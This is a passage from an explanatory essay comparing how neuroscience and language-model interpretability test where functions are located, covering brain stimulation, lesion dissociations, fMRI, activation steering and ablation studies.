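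Another experimenter, Bochefontaine, found that a responsive spot on a dog's brain could stop responding within 45 minutes while a previously unresponsive one began to produce the same effect. He suggested that one bundle of fibres branched to several places on the surface. *Localization of Functions in the Cerebral Cortex*, a journal note of 1883, calls his further assumption, that only one branch is excitable at a time, "gratuitous". But the shifting spots were a problem for anyone drawing a fixed map from a single session.

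Goltz also distrusted stimulation because current spreads, but in London he made a point that would hold even if the current stayed where the experimenter put it. A foot twitches whether one stimulates the motor nerve, the spinal cord, the brain or certain sensory nerves. He therefore said, in Star's translation, that the twitch alone cannot show what the stimulated organ does. Someone who knew only that current in the leg's nerve bends the leg might mistake the nerve for a centre for bending legs.

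According to Gamboa, Goltz was attacking the assumption that a region's normal function is whatever stimulation makes it do. Fritsch and Hitzig relied on this assumption, which their experiments did not test, when they observed that stimulating a region contracted a muscle and inferred that the region's function is to contract that muscle. Ferrier partly answered the objection by destroying the same spot in another animal. If current at a spot moves the arm and destroying the spot paralyses it, the spot is at least on the normal route to the arm. But cutting the nerve in the arm would also paralyse it, so the two results together do not show whether the spot is a centre or a connection.

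### Penfield's awake patients

Human patients can report what they experience, so stimulating their brains can reveal effects that cause no movement. From the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated in Montreal on people with epilepsy who were awake under local anaesthesia. He stimulated the cortex to find where their seizures began and which tissue he should spare. The encyclopedia entry *Penfield, Wilder Graves* gives the number of these operations as 1,132.

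Stimulating the temporal lobe sometimes produced experiences more complex than a sound or a flash. Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, describes what was probably the first case, a 14-year-old girl whom Penfield operated on in 1934. She cried out that many people were shouting and said, "They are yelling at me for doing something wrong". When Penfield asked, she said she could hear her mother and brothers. According to a textbook account, *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain*, another patient heard a Beethoven symphony so clearly that he accused Penfield of secretly turning on a radio. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* reports that such experiences ended as soon as Penfield stopped the current and came back when he restarted it.

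Penfield compared the effect to playing back a tape or film, and concluded that the brain keeps "a permanent record of the stream of consciousness". But in 1963 he and Phanor Perot counted only 40 patients with such experiences out of the 520 whose temporal lobes he had stimulated, or about 8 percent. A later review found only about 112 cases in the published literature. Surgeons now routinely stimulate the cortex of awake patients while removing tumours called gliomas, and Sjöberg knows of no such experience from those operations. Those patients differ from Penfield's, however, who had epilepsy and some of whom, including the girl, already had dreamlike experiences at the start of their seizures.

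In the 1960s the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that Penfield was not justified in taking a feeling of familiarity as proof that an experience was a memory, its vividness as proof that the memory was accurate, and the recall of trivial events as proof that the brain records everything. Dreams can also be familiar, vivid and full of trivial detail, but people don't treat them as recordings.

Sjöberg uses this to explain how a false memory could arise during surgery. The spot on the girl's temporal lobe was next to the primary auditory cortex, where current can cause a sensation of sound. She may have interpreted the sound as shouting and then, when Penfield questioned her, as her family's voices. The later review fits this explanation, since every report of remembered music or voices came from stimulation next to the auditory cortex. Nobody could check whether the girl's family had ever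 shouted at her in that way.

Itzhak Fried and colleagues showed patients faces and lines, then asked them to pick out the ones they had seen. This let them check each answer against what they had shown. When the researchers stimulated the upper temporal lobe during the recognition test, patients more often claimed to recognise items they had not been shown. Current in this region can therefore make something new seem familiar. This makes the confidence of Penfield's patients weak evidence that they were right, though it doesn't prove that all of them were mistaken.

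A more detailed recollection isn't better evidence of a real memory either. In a trial with 42 Alzheimer's patients, stimulating the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, produced apparent memories in 20 of them. At 7 volts, one patient reported helping a man find something on his property, and at 10 volts added that it had been at night around Halloween. The higher voltage could have retrieved that detail or helped the patient invent it.

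Even if stimulation evokes an accurate memory, that memory could be stored away from the electrode, because current can start activity that spreads to other areas. The auras (warning sensations) that precede temporal lobe seizures often resemble the experiences Penfield evoked. *Auras and experiential responses arising in the temporal lobe* notes that these auras often continue after surgeons remove the inner part of the lobe, even in patients whose seizures have stopped. The experiences must therefore depend at least partly on tissue that was not removed.

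### How steering works

To steer a language model towards telling the truth, a researcher needs examples that differ in truthfulness and as little else as possible. Kenneth Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They gave the model each question with a true answer and with a false one, and recorded the output of every attention head. For each head, the steering direction is

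*u* = average output with true answers − average output with false answers

While the model writes an answer, the researcher replaces the head's output *o* at every token with

*o*′ = *o* + *ασu*

Here *σ* is how much the head's activity normally varies along *u*, and *α* is the strength that the researcher chooses.

Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true answers and (1, 2) for false ones. The direction *u* is then (2, −1). If the current output is (2, 2) and *ασ* is 0.5, steering changes it to (3, 1.5). The product *o*·*u* rises from 2 to 4.5, close to the average of 5 for true answers.

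Li and colleagues did this in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads across 32 layers. They trained a probe on each head to distinguish true from false answers, then steered only the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The model's answers became more truthful while remaining informative, and steering all the heads worked no better. This seemed to show that those 16 heads hold the model's concept of truth. Researchers also steer character traits this way, often adding the direction to a whole layer's activity instead of to single heads.

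### Chosen heads and random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated this experiment and compared the chosen heads with random ones. Sixteen times, they picked 16 heads at random, computed a steering direction for each in the same way, and tried a range of strengths. Two other language models, trained as judges, rated each answer for truthfulness and informativeness. Wang and Veitch multiplied the two average ratings, because a model can avoid falsehoods without being useful if it never commits itself to anything. Steering the chosen heads produced much better scores than steering the random ones (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect.

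Wang and Veitch noticed that the choice of heads and the steering directions both came from the same recordings. If a probe cannot distinguish true from false answers in a head, the difference between that head's averages for the two is mostly noise. Steering the head may then fail because the direction is bad, even if steering it in a better direction could control truthfulness.

So they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained the edit to make true answers more likely relative to false ones, using a method that developers use to fine-tune whole models. The edit changes a layer's output *r* to

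*r*′ = *r* + (*a*·*o*)*Wb*

where *o* now contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and *W* is the grid of weights that carries them into the rest of the model. Training sets both *a* and *b*. The list *b* is the push, and Wang and Veitch forced it to be zero except at the selected heads. The product *a*·*o* sets the strength of the push for each token.

With this edit, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but the random sets that had failed in the first test often did just as well. Without the random sets' results, the chosen heads' performance would have been the strongest evidence yet that truthfulness was located in them.

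Sixteen heads might give the edit too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch repeated the test on 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of them (21 percent) matched the fine-tuned model, and none of the five had a very accurate probe. With so few heads tested, the share in the whole model could plausibly be from about 7 to 42 percent, but even the low end is more than 70 heads.

One reason is that the later layers use the output of every head, so a useful push can be applied at many places, much as a physiologist can make a foot twitch by stimulating the nerve, the spinal cord or the brain. Location still matters somewhat, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not do as well. The edit is also less local than it sounds. It pushes only through the selected heads, but the method allows *a* to use every head in the layer to set the strength of the push.

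Training probably built a new route through the random heads, so success with them shows nothing about the route the model normally uses. But training could also have built a new route through the 16 chosen heads, so success with those is no better evidence of the normal route. The chosen heads did keep a small advantage when the model only had to assign probabilities to answers the researchers supplied. They may therefore have some special connection to what the model represents as true, even though they have none to what it writes.

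Wang and Veitch's results show that an edit can succeed completely at a site no more special than many others. They tested only one property in one model, and their results do not rule out that truthfulness has a location.

### The subspace illusion

An intervention can also succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda called one form of this an interpretability illusion. It arises when researchers copy activity along a single direction, rather than the activity of a whole component, from one run of a model into another.

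A network with three neurons is enough to produce it. Let *x* be 1 for a landmark in Paris and −1 for one in Rome. The neurons take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The output always equals *x*, and all of it comes from the third neuron. The first neuron also equals *x*, but nothing later uses it. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

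Now suppose a researcher runs the network on Paris and copies in the Rome value along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. The first neuron's value is 2 lower for Rome than for Paris, and the second's is the same for both. Copying along the combined direction splits this difference between the two neurons, lowering each by 1, so the network's neurons go from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1). The output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the value for Rome. The researcher seems to have found where the network stores the city, but the direction leaves out the third neuron, the only one that normally determines the answer. The intervention used information from a neuron that has no effect on the output to activate one that is normally inactive.

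Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They proposed splitting a direction into a part that later weights multiply to zero and a part that can affect the output, then copying only the latter. In the example, copying the latter has no effect because the second neuron is 0 in both runs.

In a 2024 reply to Makelov's team, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues showed that some reasonable explanations would count as illusions under the original definition. A direction that a model really uses can include a part that later weights ignore, so finding such a part does not discredit the direction. They also argued that the illusions in real models came from the way Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its directions. The reply weakens the case for using the proposed test as a general detector of illusions. But the intervention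 in the three-neuron network clearly does use an abnormal route. The most direct sign is that the second neuron never varies until the researcher intervenes. Researchers can check for the same sign in a language model by recording whether the activity that carries their intervention's effect also varies in ordinary runs.

### Choosing the right comparison

Successful control shows that a site can influence a behaviour. That may be all an engineer needs, since steering can be useful whether or not the site is normally involved in the behaviour. But it is not evidence that the behaviour was located there. For example, Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, wrote an association that a model did not have into a single spare neuron. The desired token rose from 578th place to first among the model's predictions, while the average error on other text increased by only a quarter of one percent.

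A researcher can use control as evidence for localization only by showing that comparable sites do not work as well. Suppose an edit to 16 chosen heads makes a model truthful, and only 3 of 1,000 random sets of 16 heads can match it. That would be good evidence that the chosen heads are unusual, provided the researcher had searched equally hard for the best edit at every set. Wang and Veitch's first comparison did not meet this condition.

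The sites should also be at similar depths in the model. Oskin found that a change made before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction at the output, while one made in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths. A late site could therefore outperform a random early one merely because the signal changes less before it reaches the output.

Oskin looked for the components that produce a single prediction and compared them with random ones. At the token where the model made the prediction, he kept eight components active, set the rest to zero, and still got the same next token. Across 115 predictions, eight random components never produced the same token. This comparison is much better than none, but random components are easy to beat because most contribute little to any particular token. A harder test would use eight components from the same layers that contribute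 strongly to some other token.

As a further safeguard, neuroscientists can predict the effect of stimulation from how the cells behave without it. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome trained monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. They first recorded which direction of motion the cells at a site in the visual cortex responded to most, then stimulated that site with a weak current during the task. The monkeys' judgements tended to shift towards that direction. Krug and colleagues regard a predictable, repeatable change of this kind as a central criterion for linking a set of neurons to a particular perception. The experiment answers part of Goltz's objection, because the monkeys were already using motion signals to make the judgement, and the effect of the current depended on which signals the stimulated cells normally carried.

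## Cases where one ability fails and another survives

Comparing sites shows whether one part of a system matters more than other parts for a given ability. To learn whether the part serves that ability in particular, a researcher also has to compare abilities. Psychologists call it a dissociation when damage destroys one ability and leaves another intact.

### Why a single loss proves little

Suppose a patient with damaged temporal lobes can no longer tell shapes apart by sight but can still do so by touch. Both tasks might depend on the temporal lobes, with the visual one more vulnerable to damage, as the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber pointed out in 1955. The case therefore doesn't show that the temporal lobes serve sight and not touch. *Double Dissociation*, a study of the method by the philosopher Davies, quotes a plainer example from the psychologist Tim Shallice. Rare words are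 harder to read than common ones, so a patient who can read common words but not rare ones gives us no reason to suppose that the brain has a special part for rare words.

Teuber therefore looked for a second patient, with damage in a different place, who showed the opposite pattern. He called the combination a double dissociation. These invented scores show how it works, and how an imitation of it can arise:

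| | Touch | Sight |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 95 | 95 |
| Patient A | 94 | 55 |
| Patient B | 52 | 93 |
| Patient C | 90 | 60 |
| Patient D | 20 | 40 |

Patient A's case alone could mean that sight is the harder task. But if it were, patient B, who fails at touch, should have failed at sight too.

Patients C and D show a similar pattern, since C does better at touch than at sight and D does the reverse, but D is worse than C at both tasks. Damage to a single system could produce these scores if touch withstands mild damage but collapses under worse damage, while sight declines steadily. Shallice called this a resource artefact. To rule it out, a researcher has to compare the patients with each other on each task and find that A does clearly better than B at touch, and B clearly better than A at sight.

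A short proof shows why, and *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives it in general form. Suppose both scores depend only on *p*, the working capacity left in a single system, and more capacity never lowers either score. A beats B at touch, so A must have the larger *p*, but B beats A at sight, so B must also have the larger *p*. This is a contradiction, so one system of this kind cannot explain the scores.

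### H.M.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy whom researchers called H.M. until his death. His seizures became less frequent, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that Molaison's IQ was 112 but that he scored 67 on a memory scale with an average of 100. They also tested eight psychiatric patients who had had similar operations. Memory was impaired when Scoville had removed tissue as far back as the hippocampus, but not when he had removed only the tissue in front of it.

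H.M. could still repeat six digits in order and five in reverse, which is normal. Psychologists of the 1960s thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. If so, long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs and more, so damage could easily destroy long-term memory and spare short-term memory, even if the two were not separate systems.

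This theory implied that nobody could lose short-term memory and keep the ability to form lasting memories. In 1969 Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice described K.F., a man with an injury to the left parietal lobe who had lost the first and kept the second. When he heard two digits he could repeat only the first, yet he learned pairs of words as well as healthy people do. Shallice later recalled that when Warrington first suggested this, he told her it was "theoretically impossible". Together, the cases of H.M. and K.F. persuaded many psychologists that information can reach long-term memory without passing through the store that holds a string of digits.

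Milner found that H.M. had also kept the ability to form a lasting memory of a skill. She asked him to trace a star between two printed outlines while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Most people make many errors at first. H.M. improved over 30 attempts across three days and kept his gains overnight, although each day he had no memory of having done the task before.

The mirror drawing result was again a single dissociation, so it could mean only that skills are easier to retain than events. Better evidence came in 1996, when Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire taught people to predict the weather from sets of cards that gave unreliable clues. Amnesic patients at first learned at a normal rate but remembered little about the training session. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the basal ganglia, remembered the session but were poor at learning the predictions.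 These results show that learning a habit and remembering an event can fail separately, though they don't show where H.M.'s new skill was stored, because mirror drawing is a different task.

Lashley had searched for the trace of a maze habit and drawn conclusions about memory in general. After H.M., it made little sense for localizers and holists to argue about whether memory as a whole was in one place or spread through the brain. Forming lasting memories of events depended on the medial (inner) temporal lobe, but repeating digits and learning to draw in a mirror did not. H.M. also remembered much of his childhood, so that tissue could not have been the only store of old memories.

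After H.M. died in 2008, Jacopo Annese and colleagues cut his frozen brain into 2,401 slices, and in 2014 they published a reconstruction. They found a small, previously unknown lesion in the left frontal lobe. They also found that a substantial part of the hippocampus remained at the back on both sides, as scans in the 1990s had indicated. But Scoville had removed almost all of the entorhinal cortex, through which most signals from the rest of the cortex reach the hippocampus. We therefore cannot tell how much of H.M.'s amnesia was due to the loss of hippocampal tissue and how much to the disconnection of what remained.

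That uncertainty does not affect the conclusion that there are several kinds of memory. Many later psychologists dropped Teuber's requirement that the two patients have damage in different places, because they wanted to know how the mind is divided, not where its parts are. Without that requirement, a double dissociation is evidence of localization only if someone also establishes what the damage was.

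### How one process can cause two opposite losses

*Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (Dunn and Kirsner, 1988) argued that a single process can mimic even a double dissociation. The proof above assumes that more of the process never makes performance worse. The miniature model that Nguyen and colleagues used to explain harmful attention heads shows what can happen without this assumption. If the model multiplies a certain input by *w*, its error is *w*² on task A and (2 − *w*)² on task B. A copy with *w* = 0 has an error of 0 on task A and 4 on task B, and a copy with *w* = 2 has the reverse. The two copies show a double dissociation, although they differ in only one number.

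Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test, which they called reversed association. It requires two scores that rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. Suppose a patient E scored 30 at both touch and sight. Both scores rise from E to B in the table, but from B to A, touch rises and sight falls. No single quantity can produce all three patients' scores if each score either always rises or always falls as that quantity increases.

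Neural networks showed that crossed losses can also arise in a system that has more than one part but no part dedicated to either task. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, used networks that turned written words into meanings to model a reading disorder in which a patient may read "daughter" as "sister". Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, described a network that could develop opposite deficits, and *Commentary on Thomas* explains how. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they made better use of recurrent connections, which let activity circulate, and relied less on the earlier feed-forward connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore impaired mainly abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly concrete ones. The network used both sets of connections for every word, though a neuropsychologist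 who saw only the errors might have inferred two separate stores of words.

*Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reports a similar result for short-term memory in healthy people. A model with no separate verbal and visual stores reproduced a double dissociation between verbal and visual tasks.

Chance can also produce double dissociations. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route from input to output, and argued that they were the two tails of a bell curve. If a researcher randomly damages 1,000 copies of a network and measures how much better each copy does on one task than on the other, about 23 will be more than two standard deviations above the average and about 23 more than two below it. One copy from each end would together look like a double dissociation. Physicians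 who publish their most striking cases may be selecting in the same way.

### What the defenders of the method claim

Shallice himself warned against treating a double dissociation as proof of separate systems. His example was two patients with blind spots. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other sees at 15 but not at 9. This is a double dissociation, and the damage is in different places, but both places do the same kind of work.

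In 1986 the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza set out the assumptions needed to draw inferences from patients. Healthy people must share the same basic mental organisation, and damage must remove parts of it without creating new ones. If so, one carefully studied patient can count against a theory, while an average over patients with different damage may not describe any of them. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* defends the assumption that damage only removes parts, but limits the claim to short-term memory for words and digits. It uses the case of J.B., who like K.F. had lost mainly this kind of memory.

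Davies replies to the critics that a double dissociation supports whichever theory explains it best, and was never meant to be a logical proof. K.F. was important because the leading theory of memory ruled out such a patient. Other explanations of the case were conceivable, but they did not rescue that theory.

This is a good defence, but a convincing double dissociation shows only that two tasks do not depend on all the same things to the same degree, not that each task has its own module. In Plaut's network, for example, the crossed losses correctly showed that concrete and abstract words relied differently on two sets of connections.

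Language models allow a stricter test than patients do. Researchers can damage many copies of a model and report every result, which avoids singling out cases that arose by chance. They can also check Caramazza's assumptions by comparing different models and looking for self-repair after damage.

### Language units in models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find language areas in a person's brain (*The LLM Language Network*, 2025). They gave 18 models 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve made-up words, then selected the 1 percent of units whose activity was most reliably higher for the sentences. A unit here is one entry in the list of numbers that a layer passes on, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per list has 131,072 units.

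They then set these units to zero in ten models. An intact model continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, one model produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still finished the sentence correctly when the same number of random units were removed instead. Removing as little as 0.125 percent of the units clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while removing random units had little effect.

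This shows that the selected units matter more than typical ones, but it does not separate language from other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units fails every task because it cannot understand the question. They also looked for units specific to difficult reasoning and to understanding other people's beliefs, but found evidence for the reasoning units in only three of ten models and for the social units in only four.

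Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, also object that the language units may include many outliers, which have values up to 20 times larger than other units in the same layer, while a random sample will contain few. Outliers easily produce large differences between two sets of texts, and even a small error in their values can badly damage a model. A better control would remove equally active units that respond alike to sentences and made-up words. However, outliers do not easily explain why the language units also responded more to sentences than to sums and computer code.

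The result also depends on how many units are removed. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) selected units that respond to grammatical agreement, as in "the keys are". Removing the top 0.5 percent lowered scores on a grammar test by 5.34 percent, compared with 0.97 percent for random units. Removing the top 5 percent lowered scores by 15.17 percent, compared with 12.72 percent for random units, so most of the apparent specialisation had disappeared.

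Hanna and colleagues looked for whole circuits instead. In five models, they found the connections that supported ten tasks. Five were form tasks, which concerned the form of language, such as agreement, and five used language for something else, such as recalling a capital city. If the models had a single language network, the circuits for the form tasks should have overlapped heavily. On a scale where 1 means identical circuits, the median overlap was 0.15 between two form tasks and 0.11 between a form task and one of the other five. But a circuit for one form task performed other form tasks better than it performed the other five. The models may therefore use similar mechanisms for form tasks without using many of the same connections.

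### A crossed pattern across 46 tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested the separation in both directions. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and six models with between 24 and 123 billion weights. Each problem had a near twin with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They gave every feed-forward neuron the score

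(*z*₁ − *z*₂) × *g*

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are its values on the two problems, and *g* measures how strongly the model's preference for the correct answer responds to that neuron. They took the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task and replaced their activity with its values from the twin problem. Then they tested the model on each of the other 45 tasks.

Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent when the neurons came from another task in the same domain, and by 2.5 percent when they came from a different domain. Neurons for language tasks lowered accuracy by 20.4 percent on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 percent on tasks in other domains. Neurons for formal reasoning lowered it by 32.0 percent within their domain and 3.0 percent outside it. The within-domain drop was smallest for social reasoning, at 7.9 percent, compared with 2.0 percent outside the domain. All six models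 showed the overall pattern, and replacing the neurons' activity with averages or zeros gave similar results.

These losses cross in the way Shallice required, so a single shared resource cannot explain them, and they recur across many tasks and models. They seem to contradict AlKhamissi's finding that a model without its language units can do nothing because the two teams used different comparisons to choose what to remove. AlKhamissi's team compared sentences to made-up words, which picks out whatever a model needs to read a sentence at all. The other team compared "the key is" with "the keys are", which cancels what the two share and leaves neurons that help choose the right form. "Language" is too broad a name for what either team removed, much as "memory" was too broad for what H.M. lost.

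The neurons might simply track subject matter, since social problems mention people and physical problems mention objects. Han and colleagues argue against this by showing that GPT-2, which represents such words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks, separates only language from everything else. This comparison is weaker evidence than their direct controls for similarity between prompts, because when a model is guessing, the scores used to identify its important neurons may be mostly noise. They acknowledge that nobody has tested many of the tasks against recordings from human brains, so the match with human brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

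Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found a less consistent separation between two languages. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, they removed neurons selective for English or Chinese from 17 models. Only five models showed a full double dissociation. The interaction was positive in all 17, meaning that removing the English neurons harmed English, relative to Chinese, more than removing the Chinese neurons did. This is a weaker result than a double dissociation. If removing the English neurons raised the error by 5 points in English and 2 in Chinese, while removing the Chinese neurons raised it by 1 in both, the interaction would be positive even though removing the Chinese neurons harmed both languages equally. The asymmetry between the languages also reversed when Wu and colleagues chose the neurons by another method.

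### Memorized text and reasoning

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate recitation from reasoning in a model's weights. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the model's prediction error rises when the weights change in a particular way. Weights that help the model recite one passage may matter a lot for that passage but very little for other texts, so their average curvature is low. Weights that the model uses for many texts have a higher average curvature.

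They wrote each grid of weights as a sum of simple components:

*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ

Each component reads activity along a direction *v*ⱼ and writes along a direction *u*ᵢ, with strength *C*ᵢⱼ. Its estimated curvature is *λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ, where *μ*ⱼ measures how much activity usually arrives along *v*ⱼ and *λ*ᵢ measures how sensitive the error is to changes along *u*ᵢ. In three late layers of a model with 7 billion weights, the researchers kept components in order of curvature, highest first, until these made up 60 percent of the total, and deleted the rest.

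The edited model could recite 3.4 percent of a set of training passages exactly, down from 99.9 percent. The figure for famous quotations fell to 16.1 percent. Its scores were 95 to 106 percent of their original values on logic tests, 74 to 86 percent on questions requiring remembered facts, and 66 to 74 percent on mathematics. In one word problem, the model's reasoning was exactly the same as before, but it then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

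Exact recitation is a fragile measure because one wrong token counts as failure. A model that got each token right 97 percent of the time would complete a 48-token passage only about 23 percent of the time. But Merullo and colleagues also counted near misses, in which at least three quarters of the passage was right, and the model still recited only 8.8 percent of training passages exactly or nearly so. Some of the remaining failures may still come from early errors that caused later ones.

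The losses in arithmetic also show that "reasoning" covers abilities that can fail separately. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized some sums, or that precise calculation may need its own narrowly used directions. Edits in different places can suppress recitation. A simpler edit, which removed the weakest components from a single earlier layer, reduced it to 3.0 percent for training passages and 17.5 percent for quotations.

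The curvature edit provides half of a double dissociation. The other half would be an edit that destroys logical reasoning but leaves recitation intact. Such an edit may be hard to find, because a model probably needs much of its shared machinery to recite anything. If no such edit exists, recitation may depend on everything reasoning needs and more, which is how psychologists explained H.M.'s memory before they knew about K.F.

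## Brain scans and probes: finding where information can be read

Researchers use lesions, ablations and stimulation to disturb a system and see what changes. Brain scanners and probes only record its activity, so they test representational localization, the claim that information can be read from a small part of the system. They cannot show on their own that the rest of the system uses that information.

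### What a brain scan measures

Functional MRI (fMRI) detects the activity of nerve cells indirectly, through the blood. Active tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood than it needs. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen is weakly magnetic and dims the scanner's signal, so the signal rises when fresh blood replaces the oxygen-poor blood. The rise is usually about one percent and peaks about five seconds after the cells fire. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, boxes a few millimetres wide, each containing hundreds of thousands of nerve cells or more. The same rise in a voxel could come from a few very active cells or many slightly active ones.

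To find voxels that respond to faces, a researcher shows people alternating blocks of faces and objects, then fits an equation to each voxel's signal *y* over time *t*:

*y*(*t*) = *a* × *F*(*t*) + *b* × *O*(*t*) + *c* + noise

*F*(*t*) and *O*(*t*) are the signals expected from a voxel that responds only to faces or only to objects, allowing for the delay in the blood response. The constant *c* is the resting signal. Dividing *a* − *b* by its standard error gives a score, and the software colours every voxel whose score passes a threshold. If a voxel's signal rises by 1.5 percent for faces and 0.5 percent for objects, with a standard error of 0.2, its score is 5 and it will probably be coloured. A voxel whose signal rises by 2 percent for both scores zero and stays blank, although it responds more strongly to faces than the first voxel does. The resulting contrast map shows where there is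 good evidence that responses to the two conditions differ, not where the brain is active.

### The fusiform face area

In *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) used such a contrast to look for a region specialised for faces. In 12 of 15 people, they found an area of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the temporal lobe, that was more active for faces than for assorted objects. They marked the area separately in each person, then tested it with new comparisons in groups of five people. It responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands, and it still responded more to faces than to hands when people had to match successive pictures. The comparison with hands made it unlikely that the area responds to human body parts in general, and the matching task made it unlikely that it responds to whatever holds a person's attention. Because the researchers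 had already marked the area, they did not have to search thousands of voxels again for each comparison.

Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, questioned whether the area is specific to faces. They scanned six people looking at faces, cats, five kinds of man-made object and nonsense pictures. They recorded the whole pattern of strong and weak responses across the underside of the temporal lobe, rather than looking for the strongest response. They then split each person's scans into two halves and checked, for example, whether the pattern for chairs in one half was more like the other half's pattern for chairs than its pattern for shoes. Across all pairs of categories, this test identified the right category 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was still 94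 percent when they excluded the voxels that responded most to either category in the pair. It was 83 percent when they used only the region that responded most to faces, where the patterns differed even between categories such as bottles and chairs.

Haxby and colleagues concluded that the cortex represents faces and objects in widely distributed, overlapping patterns, and that the face area is part of a larger system for all objects. But they had shown only that a researcher could read the category from these patterns. They acknowledged that their results left open how brain damage can make a person unable to recognise faces in particular. Cowell and Cottrell, in *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, later trained a single neural network on pictures from an earlier scanning study. Its activity reproduced both Haxby's results and those of a study that seemed to contradict them. Reading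 categories from patterns may therefore not be enough to tell whether the face area is specialised for faces or part of a larger system.

### Stimulating the face area

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start, which lets researchers stimulate the face area. *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception* (Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues, 2012) describes a patient who saw the faces of people in the room change shape when current passed between two electrodes over the area. Other objects looked normal. Faces also looked normal when the researchers only pretended to stimulate, or stimulated two nearby sites that did not respond selectively to faces. The patient could still name pictures of famous people during stimulation.

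Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, tested whether the brain uses the information about other objects that Haxby had found in the face area. When they stimulated the area, a patient saw an illusory face on top of whatever object he was looking at, but the object itself did not change. Stimulating a nearby site that responded to colour made him see rainbows. Schalk and colleagues, who included Kanwisher, concluded that the area's only causal role is in seeing faces. But the current may have added a strong false signal about faces without disturbing weaker signals about the object. The patient might also have overlooked a slight change in the object while seeing a face on it.

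A larger study, *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues, 2020), found a less tidy pattern. The researchers recorded from 357 sites in eight patients and stimulated 52 sites in the fusiform gyrus. Stimulation made faces look distorted at 6 of the 24 face-selective sites and 3 of the 28 others. With so few sites, that difference could easily be chance. The current may have spread from those three sites to face-selective sites next to them, but stimulating the other 18 face-selective sites had no effect. The recordings supported localization more clearly. A computer program could detect from them when a patient was looking at a face, but without the sites selective for human faces, it succeeded in only two patients. Electrodes sample far fewer places than a scanner, so they could have missed some of the weak, widespread signals that Haxby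 used.

*Intracerebral electrical stimulation of the face-selective right lateral fusiform gyrus* (Volfart, Rossion and colleagues, 2023) extended the evidence to recognising people. The researchers asked a patient known as CJ to point to the famous face among three. She could not do it while they stimulated her right face area, and she said that all the faces looked like the same person. She could still pick out famous names.

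The face area has therefore held up as a finding. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* (2025) lists face-selective regions among the most robust and widely replicated discoveries of brain imaging. They are in roughly the same place in almost everyone, though their exact position varies enough that researchers have to find them in each person. The idea that the face area is a self-contained module is harder to defend. Volfart and colleagues cite a review of 44 people who lost the ability to recognise faces after brain damage. In 15 of them, the damage had entirely spared this region. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports a single patient in whom stimulating one face-selective region weakened the response to faces in distant ones. The area is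 part of a network for recognising faces, so the effect of stimulating it may depend on other parts of that network.

### Reverse inference

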